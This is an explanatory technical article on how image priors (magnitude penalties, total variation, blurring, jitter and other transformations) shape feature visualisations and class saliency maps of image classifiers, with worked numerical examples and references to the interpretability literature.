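# Image priors in feature visualisation and class saliency maps

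## What is optimised, and why a prior is needed

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying a neural network by computing images that strongly activate one part of it. A class saliency map marks the pixels in an existing photograph that most influence the network's output for one class. Both belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Using the network alone to compute these images or maps tends to produce fine-grained noise, so researchers add a preference, called a prior, for how the images or maps should look. The prior makes the results legible but also affects what they show.

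The network in question is usually an image classifier. Its input is an array of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Layers of simple operations, with weights that training has set, turn this array into one number per class, the class score (also called the logit). A last operation, the softmax, converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined one trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Its highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images.

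Because these operations are generally differentiable, we can calculate the rate at which a class score changes as one pixel's value increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is the list of these rates for all the pixels. Backpropagation computes it in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to compute gradients for adjusting the weights, but the methods here keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image.

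### Two tasks, one objective

Simonyan and colleagues used this gradient in two ways. First, they started from an empty image and changed it until the score of a chosen class was high. The resulting class image shows the class as the network has learned it and isn't based on any particular photograph. Second, they took a photograph and ranked its pixels by their influence on the class score. The simplest version ranks them by the size of the gradient at each pixel.

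The first procedure is a case of activation maximisation, which *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced. The method works for any scalar in the network, here called a unit: a neuron at one position, a channel (the same neuron repeated across all positions), or a class score. It also works for directions that combine many neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the original network's activations from a few active components.

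One could instead search a dataset for the photographs that excite a unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites the unit, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. An optimised image can separate the two because it need not contain a branch. It can also contain things that appear in no photograph in the dataset, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

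The standard objective is to find the image x that maximises

s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the value of the unit, R(x) is a penalty (or regulariser) that is large for images the researcher wants to discourage, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some saliency methods use an objective of the same shape, with a mask over a fixed photograph in place of the image as the thing to optimise. For images, the usual algorithm is gradient ascent:

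1. Choose a starting image x₀, either random noise or a uniform field in the mean colour of the training set.
2. Run the network on the current image xₜ to obtain s(xₜ).
3. Compute the gradients of s and of R with respect to every pixel value.
4. Step up the first gradient and down the second: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂s/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes whose ratio plays the part of λ.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the unit reaches a chosen value or after a fixed number of steps.

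Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The procedure guarantees only a local optimum, but different random starts often lead to similar pictures. Some priors have no convenient formula for R. For these, step 4 can apply an operation r, such as a slight blur, to the image itself: xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε₁ ∂s/∂x.

### Class score or probability

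The two obvious choices of s for a class image are the class score and the probability that the softmax computes from it. Most work uses the score, even though the probability is the classifier's final output.

Simonyan and colleagues gave the original reason for maximising a class's score rather than its probability, which is that the probability can rise because the other classes' scores fall. If three classes each score 4, each has a probability of one third. If the other two scores then drop to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 96%, although its score is still 4. An image that achieves this need not contain anything characteristic of the class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and took the visually weak results as confirmation of their reasoning.

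It is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a second explanation predicts the same failure. The gradient of the probability is

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ (∂sᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂sⱼ/∂x)

and the factor pᵢ in front shrinks the whole expression when the probability is small. If a classifier with 1,000 classes spreads its probability evenly over a noise image, that factor is 0.001 and the image hardly changes from step to step. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suggested that this poor conditioning, rather than the presence of the other classes, may explain the bad results.

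Optimising the logarithm of the probability could help tell the explanations apart. Its gradient is the bracket alone, without the factor pᵢ, so it no longer vanishes, though the other classes can still be pushed down. The logarithm should therefore do badly if the first explanation is right and well if the second is. The reports conflict. The logarithm worked well in the *Plug & Play* experiments, but Olah and colleagues tried a reformulation of the same kind and found it no better than the raw probability. Differences in setup might explain this. *Plug & Play* searched through a generator network, a strong prior that, according to Olah and colleagues, makes probabilities usable anyway. Olah and colleagues generally used Adam, an optimiser that rescales small gradients and so may already have removed much of the raw probability's handicap. The question seems to be open.

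The class score also has a drawback, which is that it is not selective. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and the target class may not end up with the highest score. The log-probability is the better-motivated choice for finding what distinguishes a class from similar classes.

### What comes out without a prior

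With λ set to zero, the algorithm still maximises its objective. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Carefully tuning the step size does not help. According to Olah and colleagues, a long enough run does begin to show some of what the unit detects, but the noise dominates the picture.

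These images are similar to adversarial examples, which are photographs changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to alter the classification completely. In one well-known case, a picture of a school bus is classified as an "ostrich" after such a change. The main difference is that adversarial examples start from a photograph rather than from noise. Later networks have the same problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same artefacts when the target is a direction representing a concept such as "car" or "boat", and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still lists high-frequency noise among the central challenges.

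Part of the cause is the way classifiers shrink an image as it passes through their layers. A strided convolution moves a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the image, skipping positions. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied with a stride of 2. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels of every 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth. This forms a regular grid at the finest scale the image can hold, and because the operation is linear, the grid is the same for every image. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, has a similar effect because the backward pass sends the gradient to the position of that value and leaves zeros elsewhere. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016)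 had earlier described checkerboards of this sort in images that neural networks generate.

Olah and colleagues suggested that strided convolution and pooling are an important cause of the gradient's high frequencies, though they said they did not fully understand how these arise. Later measurements support this. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient's frequency content through the layers of a ResNet50 classifier and found a jump in high frequencies at each max-pooling operation. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the jump comes from the architecture, not from training. Average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighbourhood, reduced the effect. With the high frequencies filtered out, the gradient still predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well as before.

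That last result suggests that much of the fine grid is dispensable. But it concerns single gradients, whereas activation maximisation adds up hundreds or thousands of them, and the unit really does respond to the resulting image. The noise therefore reflects the network's real behaviour rather than a numerical error, though on inputs that do not occur in ordinary use.

### The penalty as an assumed distribution

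A penalty looks like a practical fix, but it has an exact interpretation in terms of probability. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state it as a short lemma. Define a probability density over images by

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x)) = exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The logarithm of π is the objective, s(x) − λR(x), minus a constant. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the image that maximises the objective is also the most probable image under π. The second factor of π, exp(−λR(x)), does not involve the network. A penalty is a prior in the sense that this factor acts as a distribution over images that the researcher has assumed in advance.

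Nguyen and colleagues note in *Plug & Play* that leaving out the penalty amounts to treating all images as equally likely. This is a strange assumption because nearly all possible arrays of pixel values look like static, and unsurprisingly the search ends among them. A penalty on the squared pixel values corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the mean colour. This is an improvement, but it still describes photographs poorly because it treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours.

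The interpretation has limits. If s is the log-probability of a class, then exp(s) is the probability of the class given the image, and π is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for images of that class. If s is the raw class score, exp(s) is only a positive weight. Some priors, such as jitter (a small random shift of the image before each step), have no explicit density and are applied only as an operation on the image.

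The most probable image also need not resemble a typical one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in d dimensions. Its peak is at zero, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √d from zero, and the chance of a sample falling within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). For a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, d is about 155,000, so the chance is effectively nil. They therefore recommend sampling from a distribution instead of maximising it. The Gaussian is a toy case, and it shows that a peak can be unrepresentative, but not how unrepresentative a given class image is. It is still a reason not to treat an optimised image as an average member of its class.

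### From weak to strong priors

Olah and colleagues order priors by strength, from no prior to a plain search through the dataset. The weaker priors penalise simple properties of the pixels, either their magnitude or their total variation, which is the summed size of the differences between neighbours. Random transformations such as jitter, rotation and scaling favour patterns that still excite the unit when the image moves slightly. Other priors match the colours or frequencies of real photographs. The strongest are learned priors, in which a generator or another model trained on photographs restricts or steers the optimisation. Weak priors leave artefacts and govern only local detail, so a "bell pepper" image may consist of several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. Learned priors produce the most photorealistic results, but a realistic stem or leaf may come from the prior rather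 than the classifier.

The weak priors are still in everyday use. *SALVE* combines a penalty on pixel magnitude with total variation and random transformations, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies similar pixel-space techniques to features inside diffusion models, which are networks that generate images. Even weak priors influence the result. Total variation can oversmooth an image, as Zhou and colleagues observe, and the smoothness then looks like a property of the feature. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, goes further and calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", a decision about what the result may look like, made before anyone has seen it.

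## Penalising pixel magnitude

The oldest prior in this literature limits how large the pixel values may become. Erhan and colleagues imposed it as a constraint. Among all images x of a fixed size ρ, they looked for the one that maximises the unit:

maximise s(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step, then multiplies every pixel value by the same factor to bring the norm back to ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset.

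For a unit in the first layer, the result has a closed form. The unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and among images with norm ρ, the one proportional to the weights has the largest sum, so the method returns the unit's own filter. Deeper units have no such formula. Erhan and colleagues ran the ascent from nine random images per unit and found that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Their inputs were small (28 × 28 pixel digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images), so the finding may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers. The constraint limits only the norm of the whole image, so single pixels could leave the range of 0 to 1 that the digit images occupy. Forcing them to stay inside it gave worse results.

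Simonyan and colleagues used a penalty instead when they made their class images:

maximise s(x) − λ‖x‖²

They had trained their network on images with the training-set mean subtracted, so a pixel's value is its difference from the mean. The optimisation started from an image of zeros, and they added the mean image back at the end for display. The results contained recognisable pieces of the classes, such as the dog faces, fox ears and cup handles mentioned in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014).

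An image that maximises the penalised objective has the highest score of any image with the same norm, because all such images have the same penalty. It therefore also solves Erhan and colleagues' constrained problem for some ρ. In practice, a researcher can set ρ from the dataset, but there is no similarly obvious way to choose λ.

Both versions measure size from zero, and which image counts as zero is part of the prior. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, visualised a digit classifier with the penalty λ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean image of the chosen digit. This penalty moves any pixel that the classifier ignores to its average value for that digit, so a blurred "3" would appear even if the classifier had learned nothing about threes. Centring on the mean of the whole training set, as Simonyan and colleagues did, avoids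 this because that mean is the same for every class.

### A linear example

A score that is a plain weighted sum shows what the penalty does to each pixel. Take an image of four pixels and the score

s(x) = w·x = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0x₄

The first pixel is strong evidence for the class, the third is weak evidence, and the fourth has no influence. With the squared penalty, the derivative of the objective with respect to pixel i is wᵢ − 2λxᵢ. Setting it to zero gives xᵢ = wᵢ/(2λ), so at λ = 0.5 the best image is (4, 1, 0.1, 0), which equals the weights. Doubling λ halves every pixel value and keeps their proportions the same.

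Replacing the square with a sixth power gives the penalty λ Σᵢ |xᵢ|⁶. The condition becomes wᵢ = 6λxᵢ⁵ for positive weights. If 6λ = 1, each pixel is the fifth root of its weight, and the best image is about (1.32, 1, 0.63, 0). The table adds a third case, a hard bound that keeps each pixel between −1 and 1, with no penalty inside that range.

| Prior | Weight 4 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0 |
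|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, λ = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sixth-power penalty, 6λ = 1 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Hard bound at 1, starting from zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A higher exponent reduces the contrast between pixels with large and small weights. The first pixel has 40 times the weight of the third and ends up 40 times as far from grey under the squared penalty, but only about twice as far under the sixth power. The pixel with no influence stays at zero under both, but a pixel with a weight of 0.001 would reach 0.25 under the sixth power, which is easily visible next to 1.32. Under the squared penalty, it would reach only 0.001, next to 4. Since few pixels in a real network have a gradient of exactly zero, a high exponent tends to fill the whole image with visible pixels.

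*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) uses a prior that works in the opposite direction. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), the method sets pixels to zero if their values are small or if they have little effect on the unit. In the example, applying a threshold of 0.5 to the first row would leave (4, 1, 0, 0).

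In a deep network the score has no fixed weight for each pixel, but the same conditions hold wherever the ascent converges. Under the squared penalty the final image satisfies ∂s/∂xᵢ = 2λxᵢ at every pixel, so the image is proportional to the gradient of the score. If one pixel is twice as far from grey as another, the score is twice as sensitive to it at that image. Under a sixth-power penalty the score is 32 times as sensitive to it, because the penalty's derivative grows with the fifth power of xᵢ and 2⁵ = 32. The choice of exponent alone can therefore make two class images from the same network give very different impressions of how much weak evidence matters.

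### What λ changes in a ReLU network

Most image classifiers use the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values as they are. Suppose that such a network has no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying the image by a positive number c then multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by c. The ReLU passes this factor on, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), and so does max-pooling. The next layer receives an input that is c times as large, and the argument repeats up to the class score:

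f(cx) = c f(x) for c ≥ 0

Montavon and colleagues use this property to split a score exactly into contributions from single pixels. The same property causes a problem for class images. If any image has a positive score, doubling its contrast doubles the score, and this can be repeated without limit. The score therefore has no maximum without a penalty, and the resulting image depends on when the optimisation stops.

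With the squared penalty a maximum exists, and separating the image into a pattern and a contrast shows what λ does. Write x = ru, where u is an image of norm 1 (the pattern) and r is a positive number (the contrast). The objective becomes

r f(u) − λr²

For a given pattern u with a positive score, the best contrast is r = f(u)/(2λ), which makes the objective f(u)²/(4λ). For any value of λ, this is largest for the pattern with the largest f(u), which is also the pattern that Erhan and colleagues' constraint selects. So λ sets the contrast of the image but does not affect the pattern.

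The result also holds for local maxima, which are the most that gradient ascent can be expected to find. Halving λ enlarges the whole landscape of the objective, so each local maximum reappears with the same pattern at twice the contrast. The start and the step size can still affect which maximum the ascent reaches. The result also holds for other exponents. With the sixth power, the contrast is proportional to the fifth root of 1/λ, so doubling the contrast requires dividing λ by 32. Changing the exponent does change the pattern, as the linear example showed.

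Combining penalties can make the pattern depend on λ again. *SALVE* adds to the squared penalty a total variation term that grows in direct proportion to the contrast. In a bias-free network, the weight on the magnitude term would still set only the contrast, but the weight on total variation would change which pattern is optimal.

Gradient ascent also cannot start from the zero image if the network has no biases. Every weighted sum is then zero, and under the ReLU rule that Simonyan and colleagues give, the gradient passes only where the input is greater than zero, so the gradient with respect to the image vanishes. Adding a little noise to the starting image solves this. The gradient-ascent experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* started from the ImageNet mean plus small Gaussian noise to break the symmetry.

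### Biases and normalisation layers

Real classifiers usually do have biases, and these let λ influence the pattern. Consider two pixels and the score

s(x) = x₁ + 2·max(0, x₂ − 1)

The second pixel has twice the weight of the first, but because of the bias of −1 it contributes nothing until its value exceeds 1. With the squared penalty and λ = 1, the best image is (0.5, 0), because raising the second pixel above its threshold would add more to the penalty than to the score. With λ = 0.25, the best image is (2, 4), so the second pixel now appears and is the brighter of the two. Gradient ascent from a zero image would leave the second pixel at zero at either setting, because its gradient is zero below the threshold.

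In a whole network, a very small λ lets the contrast grow until the biases are negligible next to the weighted sums. With a very large λ, the image stays so close to the mean that the biases alone determine which ReLUs are active. The network is then effectively linear, and the class image is the gradient at the mean image, divided by 2λ. A faint class image may therefore show only how the network responds to a very weak pattern on a blank image, and stretching its contrast for display will not recover the features that need a stronger input.

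Photographs lie somewhere between these extremes, so it makes sense to aim for their contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) argued for this in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, because training tunes the biases of a network's first few layers to a natural working range of pixel values. They rescaled the image by the average norm of natural images before passing it to the network.

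Normalisation layers also complicate the argument. AlexNet and VGG-M, two ImageNet classifiers, contain layers that divide each activation by a measure of the activations around it. If such a layer cancelled the contrast completely, the network would satisfy f(cx) = f(x), and raising the contrast would no longer raise the score. The contrast would then be arbitrary without a penalty, and any penalty, however small, would shrink it towards zero, because fading the image would not lower the score. In practice the divisor usually includes a constant, so fading an image far enough does lower the score.

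Newer architectures differ on this point, and *SALVE* covers both kinds with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which applies fixed averages after training. Each normalisation layer then only multiplies and shifts its input, so here it acts like a bias. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which recomputes its divisor for every image and removes much of the contrast.

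There is little evidence about how normalisation affects the appearance of the images. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared AlexNet and VGG-M with VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier that has no normalisation layers. VGG-VD-16 produced much more saturated colours than the other networks when they visualised units in its convolutional layers, but more washed-out colours when they visualised class scores. They suggested that the missing normalisation probably caused both effects. One cause could produce both, since contrast depends on how steeply a unit's value rises relative to the penalty, and that may differ between layers. But VGG-VD-16 also has more layers and smaller filters, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of normalisation. A difference in colour between the class images of two architectures is poor evidence that the networks have learned different colours.

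### A soft penalty inside a hard bound

The squared penalty acts on every departure from grey, including the moderate ones that any photograph contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted a term that leaves ordinary pixel values nearly free and resists only extreme ones. Their bounded-range penalty is

N(x) = (1/HW) Σₚ (‖xₚ‖/B)^α

where the sum runs over the H × W pixels, ‖xₚ‖ = √(r² + g² + b²) is the length of the vector of red, green and blue values at pixel p, and B is a typical length for that vector. They set α = 6 and B = 80, for pixel values on the usual scale of 0 to 255 with the mean subtracted. A pixel of length 80 then contributes 1 to the average, a pixel of length 40 contributes about 0.016, and a pixel of length 160 contributes 64. The squared version would give 1, 0.25 and 4.

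Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 method also used the sixth power, but applied it to each colour channel separately, which favours changes in brightness over changes in hue. A pixel that departs from the mean by 80 in the red channel alone has an RGB vector of the same length as one that departs by about 46 in all three channels, but this method penalises it nine times as much. Taking the length of the RGB vector first gives both pixels the same penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi described the earlier bias as slight and did not measure it.

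They added a hard bound to this soft penalty, so that no pixel's vector may be longer than 2B, which is 160. After each step, the algorithm moves any pixel that exceeds the bound back into the allowed range.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that pixels tend to saturate when the hard bound is used without the soft penalty. The last row of the table above suggests why. Inside the bound nothing opposes the gradient, so a pixel with any steady influence on the score keeps moving until it reaches the limit. A pixel with a weight of 0.1 takes 40 times as many steps to get there as one with a weight of 4, but it ends at the same value. The finished image therefore shows the direction of each pixel's influence but not its size. With the soft penalty, each pixel stops where moving further would add more to the penalty than to the score, usually short of the limit.

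The bound is still useful alongside the penalty. The gradient of a sixth power grows as a fifth power, so the pull towards grey is 32 times as strong at a length of 160 as at 80. A step that carries a pixel far beyond the normal range could cause an equally large correction in the other direction, and the bound limits the size of these swings.

### Setting the penalty in practice

The squared penalty needs no extra gradient computation. With a single step size ε, the update is

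xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε(∂s/∂x − 2λxₜ) = (1 − 2ελ)xₜ + ε ∂s/∂x

so applying the penalty is the same as shrinking the image by a constant fraction at each step before adding the gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes this operation as r(x) = (1 − θ)x. It is the same computation as weight decay, a common way to keep a network's weights small during training, but with the image in place of the weights.

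The equivalence holds only for θ = 2ελ. Halving the step size while keeping θ fixed therefore doubles λ, and in a bias-free network it halves the contrast of the final image. A short run may also produce a faint image because it stops before the image reaches its final contrast. With a constant gradient and θ = 0.01, an image that starts from zero reaches about 39% of its final contrast after 50 steps and 95% after 300.

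Putting the penalty in the objective and shrinking the pixels in a separate step are no longer equivalent under Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each pixel. When the penalty is in the objective, Adam rescales the combined gradient, which does not change the resting point. When the shrinking is a separate step, Adam rescales only the gradient of the score. A constant gradient then produces steps of nearly the same size whether the weight is 4 or 0.1, and the linear example ends with its first three pixels equal, much as under a hard bound. Putting the penalty in the objective therefore better preserves the difference between strong and weak evidence in a class image.

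Choosing λ is harder, partly because units differ widely in scale. Simonyan and colleagues do not report their λ, and it would not transfer to a network whose scores were ten times as large. Mahendran and Vedaldi dealt with this by dividing each unit's value by the highest value it reaches on the ImageNet validation images, and by the squared width of the image region that can affect the unit. Together with the scaling built into N(x), this brings both terms close to 1 for a reasonable image, so they could use one set of constants for most of their activation-maximisation experiments. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018) applies the same division to networks that classify video.

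After this normalisation, the scaling argument shows how to correct λ after one run of the optimisation. The correction depends on how the typical length of the RGB vectors compares with that of photographs, which is about 80 on the scale above. If the image has three times the intended contrast, λ must be multiplied by 3 for the squared penalty and by 3⁵ = 243 for the sixth power, which is why small adjustments to λ appear to do nothing with the sixth power. In a network with biases, the correction is only approximate and may take a few rounds.

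The right strength also depends on the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a network's activations, and asked 13 people which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. People preferred at least some regularisation at every layer tested, and strong regularisation for the deepest ones. The study varied the magnitude penalty and total variation together, so its results don't separate their effects.

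Too small a λ produces saturated colours. Once the mean is added back, many pixel values fall outside the range a screen can show, and the display clips them, leaving flat patches of pure red, green or blue. Too large a λ gives a faint, grey image. Grey areas alone don't prove that λ is too large, because pixels without influence stay grey at any λ, and Montavon and colleagues describe mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour as the normal result of the squared penalty. Checking the pixel values is safer than judging the picture by eye, since many viewers stretch each image to the full range of brightness and so hide the pixel magnitude that λ controls.

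A penalty that changes the image at all must lower its score, so a somewhat lower score is not a warning sign. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, unpenalised images reached 99.99% confidence but were mostly unrecognisable, while regularised images were more recognisable and had slightly lower confidence.

Fine-grained noise, however, needs a different remedy, because the magnitude penalty sums over individual pixels without comparing neighbours. A checkerboard therefore receives the same penalty as a smooth arrangement of the same pixel values. In a bias-free network, increasing the penalty weight λ scales down the noise and the object by the same factor.

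## Penalising abrupt changes, and transforming the image

A magnitude penalty leaves fine-grained noise in place because it does not depend on how pixel values are arranged. A row of six pixels with the values −5, 5, −5, 5, −5, 5 forms the finest stripes possible, while a row with −5, −5, −5, 5, 5, 5 contains a single edge, yet the squares sum to 150 in both. More generally, any image is a sum of waves of different lengths, and its squared norm depends only on their amplitudes, so a wave two pixels long adds as much to the penalty as an equally strong one that spans the picture.

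The gradient contains a lot of high-frequency patterns, and the squared penalty does not keep them out of the image. Removing them requires either a prior that compares neighbouring pixels or a procedure that stops them from building up.

### Total variation and its exponent

Total variation penalises the differences between neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a version with an adjustable exponent β:

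R(x) = (1/HW) Σ (√(d₁² + d₂²) / V)^β

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, the sum runs over all pixels and colour channels, and V is the typical size of such a difference in a photograph. Strictly, total variation has β = 1. With β = 2 the formula is a sum of squared differences, which many papers also call total variation.

Without the scaling constants, the penalty at β = 1 is 50 for the striped row above and 10 for the row with one edge. At β = 2, the penalties are 500 and 100. Both exponents therefore penalise the stripes five times as heavily as the edge, but their effects differ when a rise is spread over several pixels. The table compares a rise from 0 to 10 in one step with the same rise in five steps of 2.

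| β | One step of 10 | Five steps of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |

At β = 1, the penalty is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gentle slope of the same height, so it does not favour blurring the edge. It still removes faint ripples, because it acts as strongly on small differences between pixels as on large ones. The image therefore tends towards flat patches with sharp borders.

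The image can also contain spikes, which are isolated pixels with values far above their surroundings. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw them at β = 1 when they reconstructed a photograph from a layer of a network. In two dimensions, the penalty for a raised area depends on the length of its border as well as its height, so a narrow peak adds little. A single pixel 10 above its surroundings adds about 34 to the penalty, while a cone of the same height with a radius of 5 pixels adds about 157. If the score depends mainly on certain sampled positions, raising only those pixels achieves a high score with the smallest penalty.

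At β = 2 the penalty is 400 for the spike and about 314 for the cone, so the spike no longer has the lower penalty. At β = 1.5 the spike's penalty is still lower, at 116 against 222, but Mahendran and Vedaldi saw no spikes there either, so the relative penalty is evidently only part of the explanation.

The drawback of β = 2 is blur. A rise of 10 spread evenly over n steps adds 100/n to the penalty, so widening an edge always reduces the penalty, and the edge spreads until further widening would lower the score by more than it lowers the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur and used β = 2 as their standard setting. Exponents below 1 match the differences found in photographs better, but they make the spikes worse.

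Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* that when the exponent β is 1, the derivative is undefined wherever neighbouring pixels are equal. A run that starts from uniform grey has this problem at every pixel. Adding a small constant to the size of each difference solves it, and setting β = 2 avoids it.

### Blurring the image

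One can blur the image slightly after every gradient step instead of adding a penalty. The two approaches are closely related, though *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) presents total variation in the objective and a separate regularisation operator as alternatives. According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty whose weight depends on the frequency of each wave.

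The earlier result about shrinking shows why. Multiplying the image by 1 − 2ελ at each step has the same effect as a squared penalty with weight λ. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, shrinks every wave by a different factor. For long waves this factor is about 1 − σ²ω²/2, where σ is the width of the blur in pixels and ω is the frequency, 2π divided by the wavelength. Setting the two factors equal gives

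λ(ω) = σ²ω²/(4ε)

Halving the wavelength quadruples the penalty. Squaring the differences between neighbouring pixels also weights long waves by ω², so a slight blur at every step is roughly equivalent to the β = 2 penalty. Baust and colleagues reach the same conclusion for continuous images. Halving the step size ε without changing the blur doubles the effective penalty.

Blurring weakens edges along with the noise, because edges contain short waves too. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) makes this objection to smoothing penalties in general. A bilateral filter reduces the damage by weighting each neighbouring pixel by its similarity in value as well as its distance, so it averages away faint ripples but keeps strong edges. With a Gaussian similarity scale of 10, a neighbour that differs by 2 keeps 98% of its weight, and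 one that differs by 40 keeps 0.03%.

This helps only when the noise is faint, since a high-contrast checkerboard also consists of large differences and the filter would preserve it. The similarity scale is one more setting to choose. *Feature Visualization* describes the improvement over ordinary blurring as slight.

The bilateral filter did less well in a comparison on brain scans. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) trained networks to detect artificial lesions they had added to the scans, so they knew which shapes the networks needed to find. For a network trained on square lesions, the optimised images contained squares and rectangles. A type of bilateral filter smoothed these images too much, possibly because of low pixel values in the background, whereas total variation had a subtler effect.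 The comparison was by eye and on a single channel, but it shows that a filter designed to preserve edges may fail to do so when the range of pixel values differs from that of photographs.

### Requiring the response to survive small changes

Random transformations work on the score instead of the pixels. The objective becomes the average score over many slightly altered copies of the image:

maximise E[s(τ(x))] − λR(x)

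where τ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, and E denotes the average over all of them. The algorithm never computes this average. At each step it draws one transformation, applies it, and passes the gradient back through it to the original image. A pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position gains little over many steps, because most of the steps move it out of place.

The kernel from *Smooth Deep Saliency*, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2, shows the effect of jitter. Without jitter, the kernel always multiplies a given pixel by the same weight, which produces the fixed grid in the gradient. If jitter shifts the image at random by 0 or 1 pixel in each direction, the kernel applies all four weights to every pixel equally often. Every pixel then has the same average gradient, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the grid disappears. Jitter works the same way in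 a deep network, but cancels the grid less exactly.

With jitter, an edge can stay sharp if the unit responds to it in a range of positions, whereas blurring penalises sharpness itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures when they maximised AlexNet's score for "tree frog". They attribute this to jitter counteracting the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation.

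Rotation and scaling leave the centre of the image in place and move pixels near the edges the most. A rotation of 5° moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, and a 5% enlargement moves it by 5. Jitter is therefore still necessary in the middle of the image, where the object often is. Rotation and scaling also interpolate between the original pixels, which weakens the finest patterns before they reach the network.

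*Feature Visualization* applies the following sequence at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The padding deals with a side effect. Eitel and colleagues found that rotating, translating and resizing left artefacts at the image borders. (What they call jitter is a random change in brightness, so their findings about it do not apply to shifts.)

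Choosing a range of transformations means assuming that those changes do not affect the unit's response. Suppose a unit responds only to lines within 2° of vertical. Averaging over rotations of up to 5° favours an image that activates the unit moderately at every angle, such as a slightly curved or fanned set of lines. The image would make the unit look less selective for angle than it is.

### Changing the path but not the objective

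Another option is to blur the gradient and leave the image alone:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε G(∂s/∂x)

where G is the blur. This looks like a minor variation on blurring the image, but Baust and colleagues show that the effects add up differently. Blurring the image smooths every earlier contribution again at each step, whereas blurring the gradient smooths each contribution only once.

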